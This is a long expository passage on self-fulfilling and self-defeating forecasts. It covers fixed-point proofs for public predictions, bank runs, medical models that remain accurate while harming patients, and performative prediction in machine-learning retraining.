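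The jumps are real, but in most elections they are small. In the election from Simon's proof, the candidate has the support of 52 per cent and loses a point and a half for each point above 50 in the forecast, so the correct forecast is 50.8 per cent. If everybody reads that as 51, the candidate gets 50.5 per cent, 0.3 points below the published figure. A survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so sampling error is a bigger concern for the pollster than rounding by readers.

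Rounding can make the pollster's work easier. Suppose the candidate loses only 0.6 points for each point the forecast is above 50. If voters read every digit, the correct forecast is 51.25. If they round to whole numbers, any forecast they read as 51 gives the candidate 51.4 per cent. The pollster can then publish 51.4, which voters read as 51, and be exactly right.

### Prices just under $40

Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, raised the same kind of objection to price forecasts. Retailers charge $39.99 rather than $40. If they are right to do so, Henshel argued, demand drops suddenly at $40, and probably again at $50, because many buyers look mainly at the first digit. Harel concludes from this that the reaction to a price forecast can't be continuous.

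Henshel's jump doesn't rule out a correct public forecast, because it is in the quantity that buyers want at each price, while the economist needs to know the price at which the harvest sells. In the crop market of the previous section, growers who expect $30 bring 40,000 sacks, which sell for $30. Suppose buyers want 4,000 fewer sacks once the price reaches $30, so that they take 40,000 sacks at just under $30 but only 36,000 at $30. If growers bring 38,000 sacks, that is too few for buyers at $29.99 and too many at $30, so the price stays at about $30. The same is true of any harvest between 36,000 and 40,000 sacks. The jump in demand therefore produces a flat stretch in the price, and $30 is still the correct public forecast.

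A jump is more serious when it is in the response of the people who react to the forecast. Suppose growers, not buyers, care about the first digit, and sow enough for an extra 4,000 sacks as soon as they read a forecast of $30 or more. A forecast of $30 then leads to a price of $28. The economist can publish $29.99 instead, and the crop will sell for about a cent and a half more than that.

The economist's best forecast is nearly correct here because the jump starts almost exactly at the diagonal. In the worst case, the diagonal passes through the middle of the jump, and the best forecast misses by half the jump's height. In the wheat market where all growers switch crops at $6, for example, the price falls from $8 to $4 at that point, so every forecast is wrong by at least $2. A $2 error makes a $6 forecast nearly worthless, and more data about wheat would not reduce it.

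How often this occurs depends on how alike people are. If a thousand equally large growers each switched at a different price, each switch would move the price by only 0.4 cents. If as many as 50 of them switched at the same price, the largest jump would be 20 cents, and some forecast would come within about 10 cents of the outcome. Growers with different soils, debts and machinery are unlikely to all switch at once, but a rule that applies to everybody could make them do so, such as a subsidy that the government pays only if the official forecast is below $6. The forecaster could still be right on average by choosing at random between forecasts on either side of the jump.

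Because continuity can fail, Harel infers that each case needs its own check for whether a correct public forecast exists. When the forecast is a single number, this check can be narrow, since the forecaster only needs to know whether the outcome falls sharply at a forecast near the diagonal, and how far it falls.

### What a theorem can show about society

Aubert's second objection to Simon was that nobody can establish facts about society by purely mathematical means, not even facts about what is possible. He also thought the proof was redundant, since past elections had already shown that a published forecast can come true. Øfsti and Østerberg likewise thought that Simon's proof rested mainly on its assumptions about society rather than on its mathematics.

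Two years later, *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling* (1984) extended the complaint to the social sciences. Aubert thought that social scientists envied physics and imitated its mathematics without its experimental basis, and that many academics cite a deep theorem "to impress or silence a colleague". In support, he quoted the economist Wassily Leontief's complaint that economics journals were full of "precisely stated but irrelevant theoretical conclusions".

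Brouwer's theorem shows that a correct forecast exists if voters react without jumps. Only a study of the voters in an actual town can show whether they do. But the claim that Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani wanted to refute didn't rest on such a study either, since Morgenstern had derived the regress of corrections from the idea of a public forecast alone. Mathematics is a suitable way to answer such an argument, because a single consistent model in which a corrected forecast is right shows that the conclusion doesn't follow.

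Simon's proof is still needed even though some published forecasts have come true. Perhaps few voters read those forecasts, or those who did were not surprised. These successes are therefore no evidence that a forecast can be right when voters react strongly, which is the case the proof covers.

Henshel's most severe remark, as Harel reports it, was that the theorem might be logically impeccable but about an empty set, meaning that no real case satisfies its assumptions. That may be strictly true of elections, since no electorate is infinitely divisible. Water isn't either, because it consists of molecules, but engineers can design pipes with equations that treat it as continuous because the error is tiny. The bound of (L + 1)/2 gives a similar assurance for forecasts. If responses to a forecast are almost continuous, some forecast is almost correct, but if they jump sharply, as when all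 growers switch crops together, the best forecast may be badly wrong. Simon returned to the subject two years after Henshel's critique, in the same journal, with *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

### Inventive reactions

A well-informed forecaster could predict all the reactions considered so far. Harel calls such a reaction "weak" if nobody is trying to make the forecast fail. A "strong" reaction also lacks that aim, but nobody can predict it, because the people who react invent something new. A "vicious" reaction is intended to falsify the forecast, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

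Harel's example of a strong reaction is an engineer whose invention stops an asteroid. He quotes the economist Bruno Frey, who argues that not even a "Master Algorithm" could foresee innovative reactions, because if they were foreseeable, people would already have used them. Harel concludes that the reaction function can't be defined in such a case and that a correct public forecast is always impossible.

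The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A definite outcome R(P) may still follow from P even if nobody can work it out in advance. If one forecast would prompt the engineer to succeed and another would not, those are facts about the engineer, even if nobody knows them yet. A correct forecast may therefore exist, and a forecaster may even publish it by luck, but the engineer's inventiveness removes any reliable way to find it.

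Grunberg and Modigliani in effect excluded inventive reactions by assuming that a correct private forecast is possible. Harel grants that most behaviour is not inventive, and that inventions can make private forecasts wrong too, because people also invent things without having read a forecast. But a public forecast poses a special difficulty because it can cause the invention. Without the warning, the engineer would probably have worked on something else.

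The error this adds to an approximate forecast depends on what people could invent. If no new farming method could move the price of a crop by more than a dollar, a forecast of $30 that would otherwise be correct will be off by at most a dollar. The asteroid forecast can't be approximately right, because the asteroid either hits or misses. If the forecast is that it will hit, people invent a way to stop it, and if the forecast is that it will miss, they relax and it hits.

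A physicist could publish a probability instead, but an accurate one might leave the Earth in more danger than an inaccurate one. Suppose the engineers' chance of success is nine tenths of the published chance of impact, P, because a more alarming forecast brings them more money and help. The actual chance of impact is then 1 − 0.9P, and the correct forecast, where this equals P, is about 53 per cent. Publishing 100 per cent would be inaccurate but would reduce the chance of impact to 10 per cent.

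### Readers who want the forecast to fail

Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that no public forecast can be correct if the people it concerns are determined to prove it wrong. They compared the situation to matching coins, a game in which two players each put down a coin, and one wins if both coins show the same side while the other wins if they differ. If the first player has to show the coin before the second chooses, the second always wins. A forecaster who publishes a forecast is in the first player's position, because people can see the forecast before they decide what to do.

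Harel turns this into a game with two stages. A scientist publishes a forecast of some quantity and gets a point if it is right. An opponent, who controls the quantity, then sets its value and gets a point if the forecast is wrong. The opponent wins by choosing any value other than the forecast, so the scientist always loses. On the graph, the opponent's reaction must jump over the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. If the opponent reacted without jumps, at least one forecast would come true.

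Grunberg and Modigliani thought that this case "does not seem to be empirically important". They had good reason to think so for a market with many small sellers. If one of the thousand wheat growers planted the wrong crop out of spite, the grower would move the price by less than a cent and lose part of a year's income.

Harel thinks this dismissal is hasty and describes a market in which the sellers have more to gain. A government economist sets a controlled price for wheat, based on forecasts of how much people will buy and growers will produce at that price. The forecasts have been accurate, so growers who complain that the price is too low convince nobody. They then deliberately produce less than the economist forecast, accept a lower profit for a season and point to the shortage as proof that the economist was wrong. If the minister then raises the price, the growers gain more than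 they lost.

Harel suggests that something like this may explain why shortages often follow price controls in markets dominated by a few firms, and mentions Hungary's controls on food prices. The evidence is thin. A price cap already gives firms a reason to produce less, because they earn less on each sale, and a shortage looks the same whatever the motive. Harel accepts that there may be other explanations and that firms would hide such a plan. The example does show that the sellers who could carry it out are those who are large enough to affect the total and expect to deal with the same forecaster again.

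Harel's opponent wins even if the forecast is off by a single cent. To make a forecast useless, opponents need to control a large part of the outcome. Suppose 2 per cent of voters want to embarrass a pollster and wait for the forecast before they decide, while the rest ignore it and split evenly between two candidates. The hostile voters can give a candidate anything from 49 to 51 per cent. They can make every exact forecast fail, but if the pollster forecasts 50 per cent, they can't push the error above one point. But if the pollster names a winner instead, they can vote for the other candidate, who then wins by 51 per cent to 49.

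## When several forecasts would each come true

When readers are eager to follow a forecast, several different forecasts can each come true, whereas hostile readers can leave the forecaster with no correct forecast. The 1954 proofs show that at least one fixed point exists, but there may be more.

Suppose a candidate would get 48 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, in a race that voters had assumed was even. Suppose also that the bandwagon effect is very strong, so that each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 adds two points to the candidate's vote, and each point below 50 takes two away:

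R(P) = 0.48 + 2(P − 0.5)

The result is 0 wherever this formula gives less than 0, and 1 wherever it gives more than 1. If the pollster publishes 52 per cent, the candidate gets 52 per cent. If the pollster publishes 0 per cent, nobody votes for the candidate, and if the pollster publishes 100 per cent, everybody does. So forecasts of 0, 52 and 100 per cent are all correct. The candidate loses after the first and wins after the other two, so the pollster can decide who wins and still publish a correct forecast.

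Requiring forecasts to match the result would have stopped a pollster from changing the winner in the elections used to illustrate Simon's proof, but it wouldn't in this election. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber considers an influential blogger who favours one candidate but wants to make an honest prediction, and suggests that the blogger should presumably predict the largest fixed point. In this election, the blogger would therefore announce that the candidate will get every vote.

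Several forecasts can each come true only if people react strongly to the forecast. If the result always rises by less than one point for each extra point in the forecast, at most one forecast can be correct.

### Stable and unstable fixed points

The forecast of 52 per cent is correct, but revising a nearby forecast to match its result moves it further from 52. If the pollster publishes 53, the candidate gets 54. A pollster who kept replacing the forecast with the result it would lead to would go from 53 to 54, 56, 60, 68, 84 and finally 100. Starting from 51, the forecast would fall to 50, 48, 44, 36, 20 and finally 0.

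The slope of R at the fixed point explains this. If a forecast is slightly away from a fixed point, the outcome's distance from that point is roughly the forecast's distance multiplied by the slope. A fixed point is stable if the slope there is between −1 and 1, because the outcome is then closer to it than the forecast was, and unstable if the slope is above 1 or below −1. In this election the slope is 2 at 52 per cent and zero at 0 and 100, so only the two extreme forecasts are stable.

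An unstable fixed point can be the only one. The underdog election in the section on Simon's proof had a single correct forecast, 50.8 per cent, but the slope there was −1.5, so repeated corrections swung the forecast further and further from it. An unstable fixed point is still a correct forecast, so a pollster who publishes exactly 52 per cent, once, will be right.

### Two correct forecasts for one bank

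Merton told the story of a sound bank that a rumour destroyed. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained why a sound bank can fail this way. Banks promise to repay depositors at any time, but they lend the deposits out for years and lose money if they call the loans in early.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model with 100 people who each deposit $1. The bank puts the money into investments that pay $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if sold after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and after two years it divides whatever is left among the rest.

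If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank has to sell $32 of its investments. The remaining $68 grows to $136, and the 75 patient depositors get about $1.81 each, more than they would have got by withdrawing early.

But suppose a patient depositor expects everyone else to withdraw after one year. The bank can pay $1.28 to only 78 people before its $100 runs out, and anyone who waits will get nothing. So the patient depositor and all the others join the queue, and the bank fails.

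Diamond calculates that patient depositors will withdraw early if they expect more than 56.25 per cent of all depositors to do so. If they fully believe a published forecast of early withdrawals, 25 per cent of all depositors will therefore withdraw early when the forecast is below 56.25 per cent, and everybody will when it is above. Forecasts of 25 and 100 per cent are both correct, and both are stable. After a forecast of 27 per cent, 25 per cent withdraw, and after a forecast of 97 per cent, everybody does. The reaction function jumps between the two, but because the jump is upwards, it doesn't prevent a forecast from being exactly right.

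The two forecasts are equally accurate, but depositors do much better after the first. After the forecast of 25 per cent, each gets at least $1.28. After the forecast of 100 per cent, 78 get $1.28 and the other 22 share the remaining 16 cents. Diamond and Dybvig show that a run leaves all depositors worse off than if they had held the investments themselves.

Almost anything that all depositors can see may determine which of the two outcomes occurs. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". Diamond adds that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect others to act on it. If a run followed, they would have predicted the other depositors' behavior correctly.

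How much credibility a forecaster needs depends on what depositors already expect. In this example, a forecaster needs less credibility to start a run than to stop one. If depositors expect only 25 per cent to withdraw, a forecast of 100 per cent starts a run once they give it a weight of more than about 42 per cent. If they already expect everyone to withdraw, a forecast of 25 per cent stops the run only if they give it a weight of more than about 58 per cent.

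Diamond and Dybvig's remedies change the reaction function, so that nobody has to choose the right forecast. Suppose the bank announces that it will stop paying out once 25 people have withdrawn. Patient depositors then know they will get $1.81 if they wait, whatever the others do, so they have no reason to run. The reaction function becomes flat at 25 per cent, and a forecast of 100 per cent is no longer correct.

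This works well only if the bank knows how many people will need their money early. If the number varies, a bank that stops paying may turn away people who need cash. Government deposit insurance avoids this problem, because the government can raise taxes after it sees how many people have withdrawn. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge that insurance may affect the risks that bank managers take, which their model leaves out.

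### A newspaper that publishes the chance of a run

Depositors in Diamond's example either all run or don't run at all. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives a smoother case, in which a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is P, the actual probability is

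R(P) = P − 1.5(P − 0.1)(P − 0.6)(P − 0.9)

The last term is zero when P is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those are the three correct forecasts. The table shows what happens after these forecasts and some others.

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

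The slope of the curve is 0.4 at 10 per cent, 1.225 at 60 per cent and 0.64 at 90 per cent. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are therefore stable, and the forecast of 60 per cent is unstable. If the newspaper kept updating its forecast to match the actual probability, it would end up at 10 per cent if it started anywhere below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it started anywhere above.

Even the incorrect forecasts miss by at most about 8 percentage points, which readers could hardly detect because a single bank either suffers a run or doesn't. Requiring accuracy therefore barely limits what the newspaper can publish, though the choice of forecast can make a run nine times as likely. The paper suggests that people could use an AI system that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. This restriction matters more because a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may prefer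 one fixed point to another for reasons that have nothing to do with depositors.

### Groups of hermits and trackers

In Palacio-Vera's model, trackers cooperate once they expect a large enough share of the others to do so, and hermits stop cooperating at that point. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, the curve lies along the whole diagonal, so every forecast is correct. A mixture of hermits and trackers has only one fixed point, which is stable. If there are equal numbers of each, their reactions cancel out, so the forecast doesn't affect how many people cooperate.

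Palacio-Vera concludes that Grunberg and Modigliani's results are valid only if a significant share of the group are hermits. But a group of trackers has many fixed points, so it doesn't contradict their fixed-point proof. It does lack a correct private forecast. Palacio-Vera thinks that even when hermits are present, a private forecast can be correct only if the equilibrium is unique and stable, and the group reaches it before the equilibrium moves.

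A group with only one correct forecast can behave much like a group with infinitely many if it returns to equilibrium slowly. Suppose the slope falls evenly from 1 to −1 as hermits replace trackers. A group with 1 per cent hermits then has a slope of 0.98 and a single correct forecast, but a forecast 20 points away from it misses by only 0.4 points. If people then expect each round's outcome to repeat in the next, the group takes about 34 rounds to drift halfway back to its equilibrium, and until then a trusted forecaster can steer it almost anywhere.

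Palacio-Vera lists straight-line reactions and the absence of threshold effects among his model's limitations. A straight line can cross the diagonal once or lie along it, but it can't cross three times, as the newspaper's curve does. Diamond's bank has two correct forecasts because all its patient depositors change their minds at the same point.

### Does self-fulfilment matter for prediction?

Harel holds that self-fulfilling reactions, unlike self-defeating ones, pose no special problem for prediction. He is right if a forecaster's only aim is to publish something that turns out to be true. The pollster has three correct forecasts to choose from, while the economist whose growers all switch crops at $6 has none.

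But people who ask whether their bank will survive want more than that. Two economists with the same model and the same information about Diamond's bank could write opposite forecasts, and whichever published first could be right. The bank's accounts don't determine whether it survives, so the economist who publishes a forecast partly decides the outcome.

### Accurate medical predictions that harm patients

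In the bank example, anyone can see which correct forecast is better. Hospitals may find it harder, because they often judge a prediction model by its accuracy. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how a model can stay accurate while patients die because of it. Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer:

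1. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all these patients, and wants to spare some of them the side effects.
2. Researchers use its old records to build a model that predicts, from how fast a tumour is growing, whether a patient will survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance.
3. The hospital decides to treat only patients with a good predicted chance, on the assumption that the side effects are worth bearing for people who will live longer.
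4. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital has therefore withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping, and continues to treat those who gain nothing from it.
5. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die even sooner. The gap between the two groups widens, so the model is better than before at telling survivors from non-survivors.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. With radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, 70 and 30 survive. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months.

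Researchers often measure a model's "discrimination" by the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. With these numbers, discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model "self-fulfilling" if its discrimination stays the same or improves once doctors use it, which differs from the usual meaning. In simulations, they found harmful models of this kind without assuming extreme treatment effects, and discrimination rose by more than 0.1 for some of these models.

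Discrimination can improve or worsen because patients are doing better. It could improve if the hospital had treated nobody and then began treating the patients with the best prospects. If doctors give effective drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people will have one, and the model will seem worse at picking out the people who will. A hospital that dropped the model for this reason would harm its patients.

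A calibration check would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30 per cent now survive. It would also detect a change if survival had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it has changed nobody's treatment, or has changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

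If the researchers then update the model with the new data, it will predict 30 per cent for these patients. The hospital will withhold radiotherapy, 30 per cent will survive, and the forecast will be correct. With a different rule, the hospital could have two correct forecasts. Suppose it treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 40 per cent. If the model predicts 50 per cent for patients with fast-growing tumours, they get radiotherapy and 50 per cent survive. If it predicts 30 per cent, they don't, and 30 per cent survive. The hospital can't use accuracy to choose between the two models, although 20 more patients in every 100 survive with the first.

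Predictions of this kind can also stop doctors from learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule against offering ECMO to patients with less than a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival. ECMO is a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients in this group, doctors stop offering them ECMO and more of them may die. Even if ECMO machines later improve, the doctors won't find out whether these patients could now benefit.

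*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about. For example, doctors may stop treating a patient because they expect the patient to die. Even if the patient would have died anyway, the death can't show whether the doctors were right.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction that they would do poorly, though this leaves less data to learn from. King and Mertens, who write on the ethics of prediction, trace such feedback loops to failures of accountability, in which nobody makes the necessary corrections. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers but not to others. Comparing the outcomes of the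 two groups' patients would directly measure the model's harm or benefit, whether or not its predictions were accurate.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

A forecast can have several fixed points even if nobody publishes it. Reaber considers a student who is about to ask a classmate, Laila, on a date and thinks she will notice how confident the student is. If her answer depends on this confidence, how confident should the student be?

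A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Let *f*(*c*) be the chance that Laila says yes if the student's credence in a yes is *c*. If the student has a credence of 0.3 but knows that this makes the chance of a yes 0.5, the credence is irrational because it differs from the known chance. Reaber concludes that a rational credence must satisfy *f*(*c*) = *c*. The argument requires the student to know both *f* and their own credence exactly.

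If there are several such credences, the student's evidence may not favour any of them. Reaber considers two rules for what rationality requires, one selecting the fixed point closest to 0.5 and the other the one furthest from it. Either rule can end in a tie. The second has some support from the idea that beliefs should be as accurate as possible, because someone who is 99 per cent sure of something with a 99 per cent chance of happening can expect to be closer to the truth than someone who is undecided about an even chance. Reaber still finds it implausible that rationality requires people to pick extreme beliefs, and is inclined to think that rationality provides no informative rule for choosing.

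In one of Reaber's cases, the king of Mars captures someone and makes them his advisor. Each morning the advisor reads a prisoner's case history, and the king finds out the advisor's credence that the prisoner will be executed. He then makes the chance of execution equal to that credence. As in a group of trackers, *f*(*c*) = *c* for every *c*, so no credence is mistaken. After many mornings, the advisor might come to feel that forming a belief about a prisoner is the same as deciding the prisoner's fate.

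Many philosophers deny that anyone can rationally choose a belief in this way, because beliefs should respond to evidence. David Velleman thinks this overgeneralises from ordinary cases, in which a belief has no effect on its own truth. Reaber leans towards Velleman's view, partly because forbidding people to choose such beliefs would not make the beliefs more accurate.

There may also be no rational credence at all. Suppose Laila has a 90 per cent chance of saying yes if the student's credence is 0.5 or less, and a 10 per cent chance if it is higher. Then no credence the student could have would match the resulting chance. Reaber thinks this kind of dilemma arises only for idealised minds, partly because nobody can read a credence precisely enough to react so sharply at 0.5. A pollster with no correct forecast can stay silent, but silence doesn't help the student, because Laila reacts to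 what the student believes.

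## How a forecaster can find a correct forecast without knowing the reaction

An economist who doesn't know how growers will react to a forecast can still publish one, see what the harvest sells for, and publish that price as the next spring's forecast. Unlike the calculations in the 1954 proofs, this method doesn't require knowing the reaction function. Whether it leads to a correct forecast depends on how strongly growers react.

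In the crop market of Grunberg and Modigliani's proof, a forecast of P leads to a price of 45 − 0.5P. Suppose growers of another crop respond three times as strongly, so that the price is 45 − 1.5P. The correct forecast is $30 in the first market and $18 in the second. The table shows the forecasts and prices when an economist starts with a forecast of $20 in both markets and after that forecasts the previous year's price. Growers always believe the forecast.

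| Year | Forecast if the price is 45 − 0.5P | Forecast if the price is 45 − 1.5P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $35.00 | $15.00 |
| 3 | $27.50 | $22.50 |
| 4 | $31.25 | $11.25 |
| 5 | $29.38 | $28.13 |
| 6 | $30.31 | $2.81 |
| 7 | $29.84 | $40.78 |

In the market with the weaker reaction, the forecast's distance from $30 halves every year. In the market with the stronger reaction, the forecast's distance from $18 grows by half every year, until the seventh harvest sells for $0. After that, the forecasts alternate between $0 and $45.

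Buck thought the 1954 theorem described a process like this, in which a forecaster publishes one failed forecast after another and eventually "catches up" with the people who react. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this reading an "admittedly tempting mistake". The theorem doesn't require the published forecasts to converge. In the market with the stronger reaction, a forecast of $18 is correct even though copying last year's price doesn't lead to it.

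The economist can get closer to a correct forecast by publishing the midpoint between last year's forecast and last year's price. The forecasts in that market then run $20, $17.50, $18.13 and $17.97. The economist can also use the halving method from Simon's proof on real harvests, by checking each year whether the price was above or below the forecast. Ten harvests narrow a range of $0 to $50 down to 5 cents, however strong the reaction is, as long as it has no jumps.

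Hardt (2026) points out in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that two harvests are enough to find the correct forecast if the reaction function is a straight line. In the market with the stronger reaction, a forecast of $20 led to a price of $15, and a forecast of $15 led to $22.50. Lowering the forecast by $5 raised the price by $7.50, so the slope is −1.5. The line with that slope through the first result is 45 − 1.5P, where P is the forecast. On this line, a forecast of $18 leads to a price of $18, so the economist can publish $18 in the third year.

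All these methods need conditions to stay the same from year to year. Hardt shows that if the reaction changes between rounds, two results are no longer enough to identify it without further assumptions. A drought can also cause an error. Suppose the halving method has reached a forecast of $18.75, which would normally lead to a price of $16.88, but a drought raises the price to $20. The economist wrongly concludes that the correct forecast is above $18.75, and discards the part of the range that contains the correct forecast, $18.

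An economist who has to publish before learning anything about the reaction may do best with a forecast that is wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* reaches this conclusion for forecasters who are unsure how a policymaker will respond, even if they want only to minimise their squared error. Suppose the price in the crop market is equally likely to be 45 − 0.5P or 45 − 1.5P, where P is the forecast. A forecast of $22.50 would be right on average, because it would be either $11.25 too low or $11.25 too high. But a forecast of $21.18 has a smaller expected squared error, although the price then exceeds the forecast by $2.65 on average. Lowering the forecast reduces the error where growers react strongly by more than it increases the error where they react weakly.

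### Retraining a model

Companies that use machine learning often correct their models by trial and error. They fit a model to data, use it, collect new data and fit the model again. If the model's predictions have changed what people do, the new data reflect that. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt worked out the conditions under which the retrained models converge.

Their theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two describe the loss, which is the measure of error that the company minimises: γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Retraining converges to a single model, which further retraining leaves unchanged, if

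ε < γ/β

If the model is one number and the loss is squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the reaction's slope lies between −1 and 1. The crop market with a slope of −0.5 meets this condition, but the one with a slope of −1.5 doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the retraining result follows from Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem. Banach's theorem applies only when each round of correction shrinks the distance between any two forecasts, but unlike Brouwer's, it guarantees a single fixed point that repeated correction leads to. They add that the retraining result doesn't require a perfect private forecast, which Grunberg and Modigliani had assumed.

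A reaction within the limit can still make retraining slow. Suppose a video's quality alone would lead viewers to watch 10 minutes of it, but the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch, so actual watch time is 10 per cent of that figure plus 90 per cent of the platform's prediction. If the platform predicts 2 minutes, people watch 2.8. The prediction looks nearly right, and after seven rounds of retraining it has only reached about 6 minutes. Hardt proves that retraining can still identify the better videos, even if the platform affects watch time far more than quality does, provided that the platform rescales its predictions after every round.

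When the reaction is too strong for the 2020 theorem, a forecaster can still use halving to choose one number, but not to choose a model with thousands of parameters. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) report a result by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues that finding even one stable model under such a strong reaction is, in general, as hard as finding the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem. Computer scientists regard that problem as intractable when there are many dimensions.

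### Stable and optimal predictors

The model that retraining settles on is "performatively stable", meaning that no other model would have a smaller loss on the data that result from using the stable one. A model is "performatively optimal" if it has the smallest loss when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. The 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner uses a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ.

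Suppose a coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each further point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to that chance. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. After a forecast of 83.3 per cent, the coin lands heads only 76.7 per cent of the time. That forecast is nearly 7 points too high, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because overstating the chance of heads makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict.

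Of the stable and optimal forecasts in this example, only the stable one is a fixed point. The 2020 paper proves that the two are close together if the loss is curved enough and neither the loss nor the data change too abruptly. A forecaster who retrains will settle on the stable forecast, because data collected under one forecast don't show what would have happened under another.

### The prestige loop

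Growers will stop believing an economist whose errors grow every year, while a run of accurate forecasts will make them more trusting. Trial and error can therefore change the reaction the forecaster is trying to discover. Richard Henshel studied this problem under the name "prestige loop", which *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (Aligica, 2009) treats as the key concept of his work. A good record makes a forecaster more credible, so people react more strongly to the forecasts. If their reaction moves the outcome towards the forecast, the record improves further.

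Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote without a forecast, and a fully trusted forecast adds 0.6 points for each point it is above 50. A pollster whose surveys overrate the candidate publishes 56 per cent. If voters ignore the forecast, it is 4 points too high. If they give it half weight, the candidate gets 53.8 per cent and the error is 2.2 points. If they trust it completely, the candidate gets 55.6 per cent and the error is 0.4 points. Over a series of such elections, the pollster could gain a reputation for accuracy without improving the surveys.

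King and Mertens observe that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal, so neither people nor machines detect the mistakes behind them. This pollster does get an error signal, but it weakens as voters' trust grows.

Credibility makes an unadjusted forecast less accurate in the crop market, although it makes the election forecast more accurate. An economist who publishes the private forecast of $25 will be right as long as growers ignore it. But the more that success leads growers to trust the forecast, the further the price will rise above it, unless the economist adjusts later forecasts as trust grows. Henshel (1993) posed the general question in the title *Do self-fulfilling prophecies improve or degrade predictive accuracy?*, and the subtitle adds that sociology and economics "can disagree and both be right".

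Learning the reaction from two results also fails if voters' trust changes between them. Suppose voters half trust the pollster in one election, when a forecast of 52 leads to a result of 52.6. In the next, they trust the pollster completely, and a forecast of 54 leads to 54.4. The pollster calculates a slope of 0.9 from these results and publishes 58 in the third election. The true slope is now 0.6, so the candidate gets 56.8 per cent. The correct forecast would have been 55.

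The loop probably matters most for a few prominent forecasters. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, notes that markets rarely respond to a single investment manager. But many people react to well-known forecasters who have been right before and add to their credibility by investing their own money in line with their predictions.

### Forecasts that pass tests

Perdomo found a method that works however strongly people react, because it only requires something weaker than a fixed point. Suppose a hospital sees each arriving patient's features x, such as age and smoking history, and publishes a forecast p of their risk of heart disease. The outcome y is 1 if the patient develops the disease and 0 otherwise. The forecast may affect the patient's treatment and habits, so the chance of disease can depend on p. This dependence can take any form, and the hospital doesn't need to know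 it. The method assumes that outcomes are bounded, that patients keep coming from the same population, and that each patient's outcome depends only on their own features and forecast.

The hospital checks its forecasts with a set of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, and the forecasts pass if the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero. If c is always 1, the forecasts pass when the average forecast matches the share of patients who develop the disease. If c is 1 for smokers and 0 for everybody else, the two have to match among smokers. Another test might give more weight to patients the closer their forecast is to 70 per cent. If the forecasts pass every test in the set, nobody who relies on those tests can distinguish the real outcomes from invented ones drawn with the forecast probabilities.

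Perdomo adapts a method from online calibration, where the forecaster faces an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra pioneered this field in the 1990s. K29, one of the algorithms Perdomo uses, comes from 2005 work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues.

With a single test, K29 keeps a running total A of c(x, p) × (y − p) over all past patients. When a new patient arrives, it chooses the forecast as follows:

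1. If c(x, 1) × A is zero or positive, it publishes 1.
2. Otherwise, if c(x, 0) × A is zero or negative, it publishes 0.
3. Otherwise, c(x, p) × A is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, and the algorithm uses repeated halving to find a p in between where it is zero.

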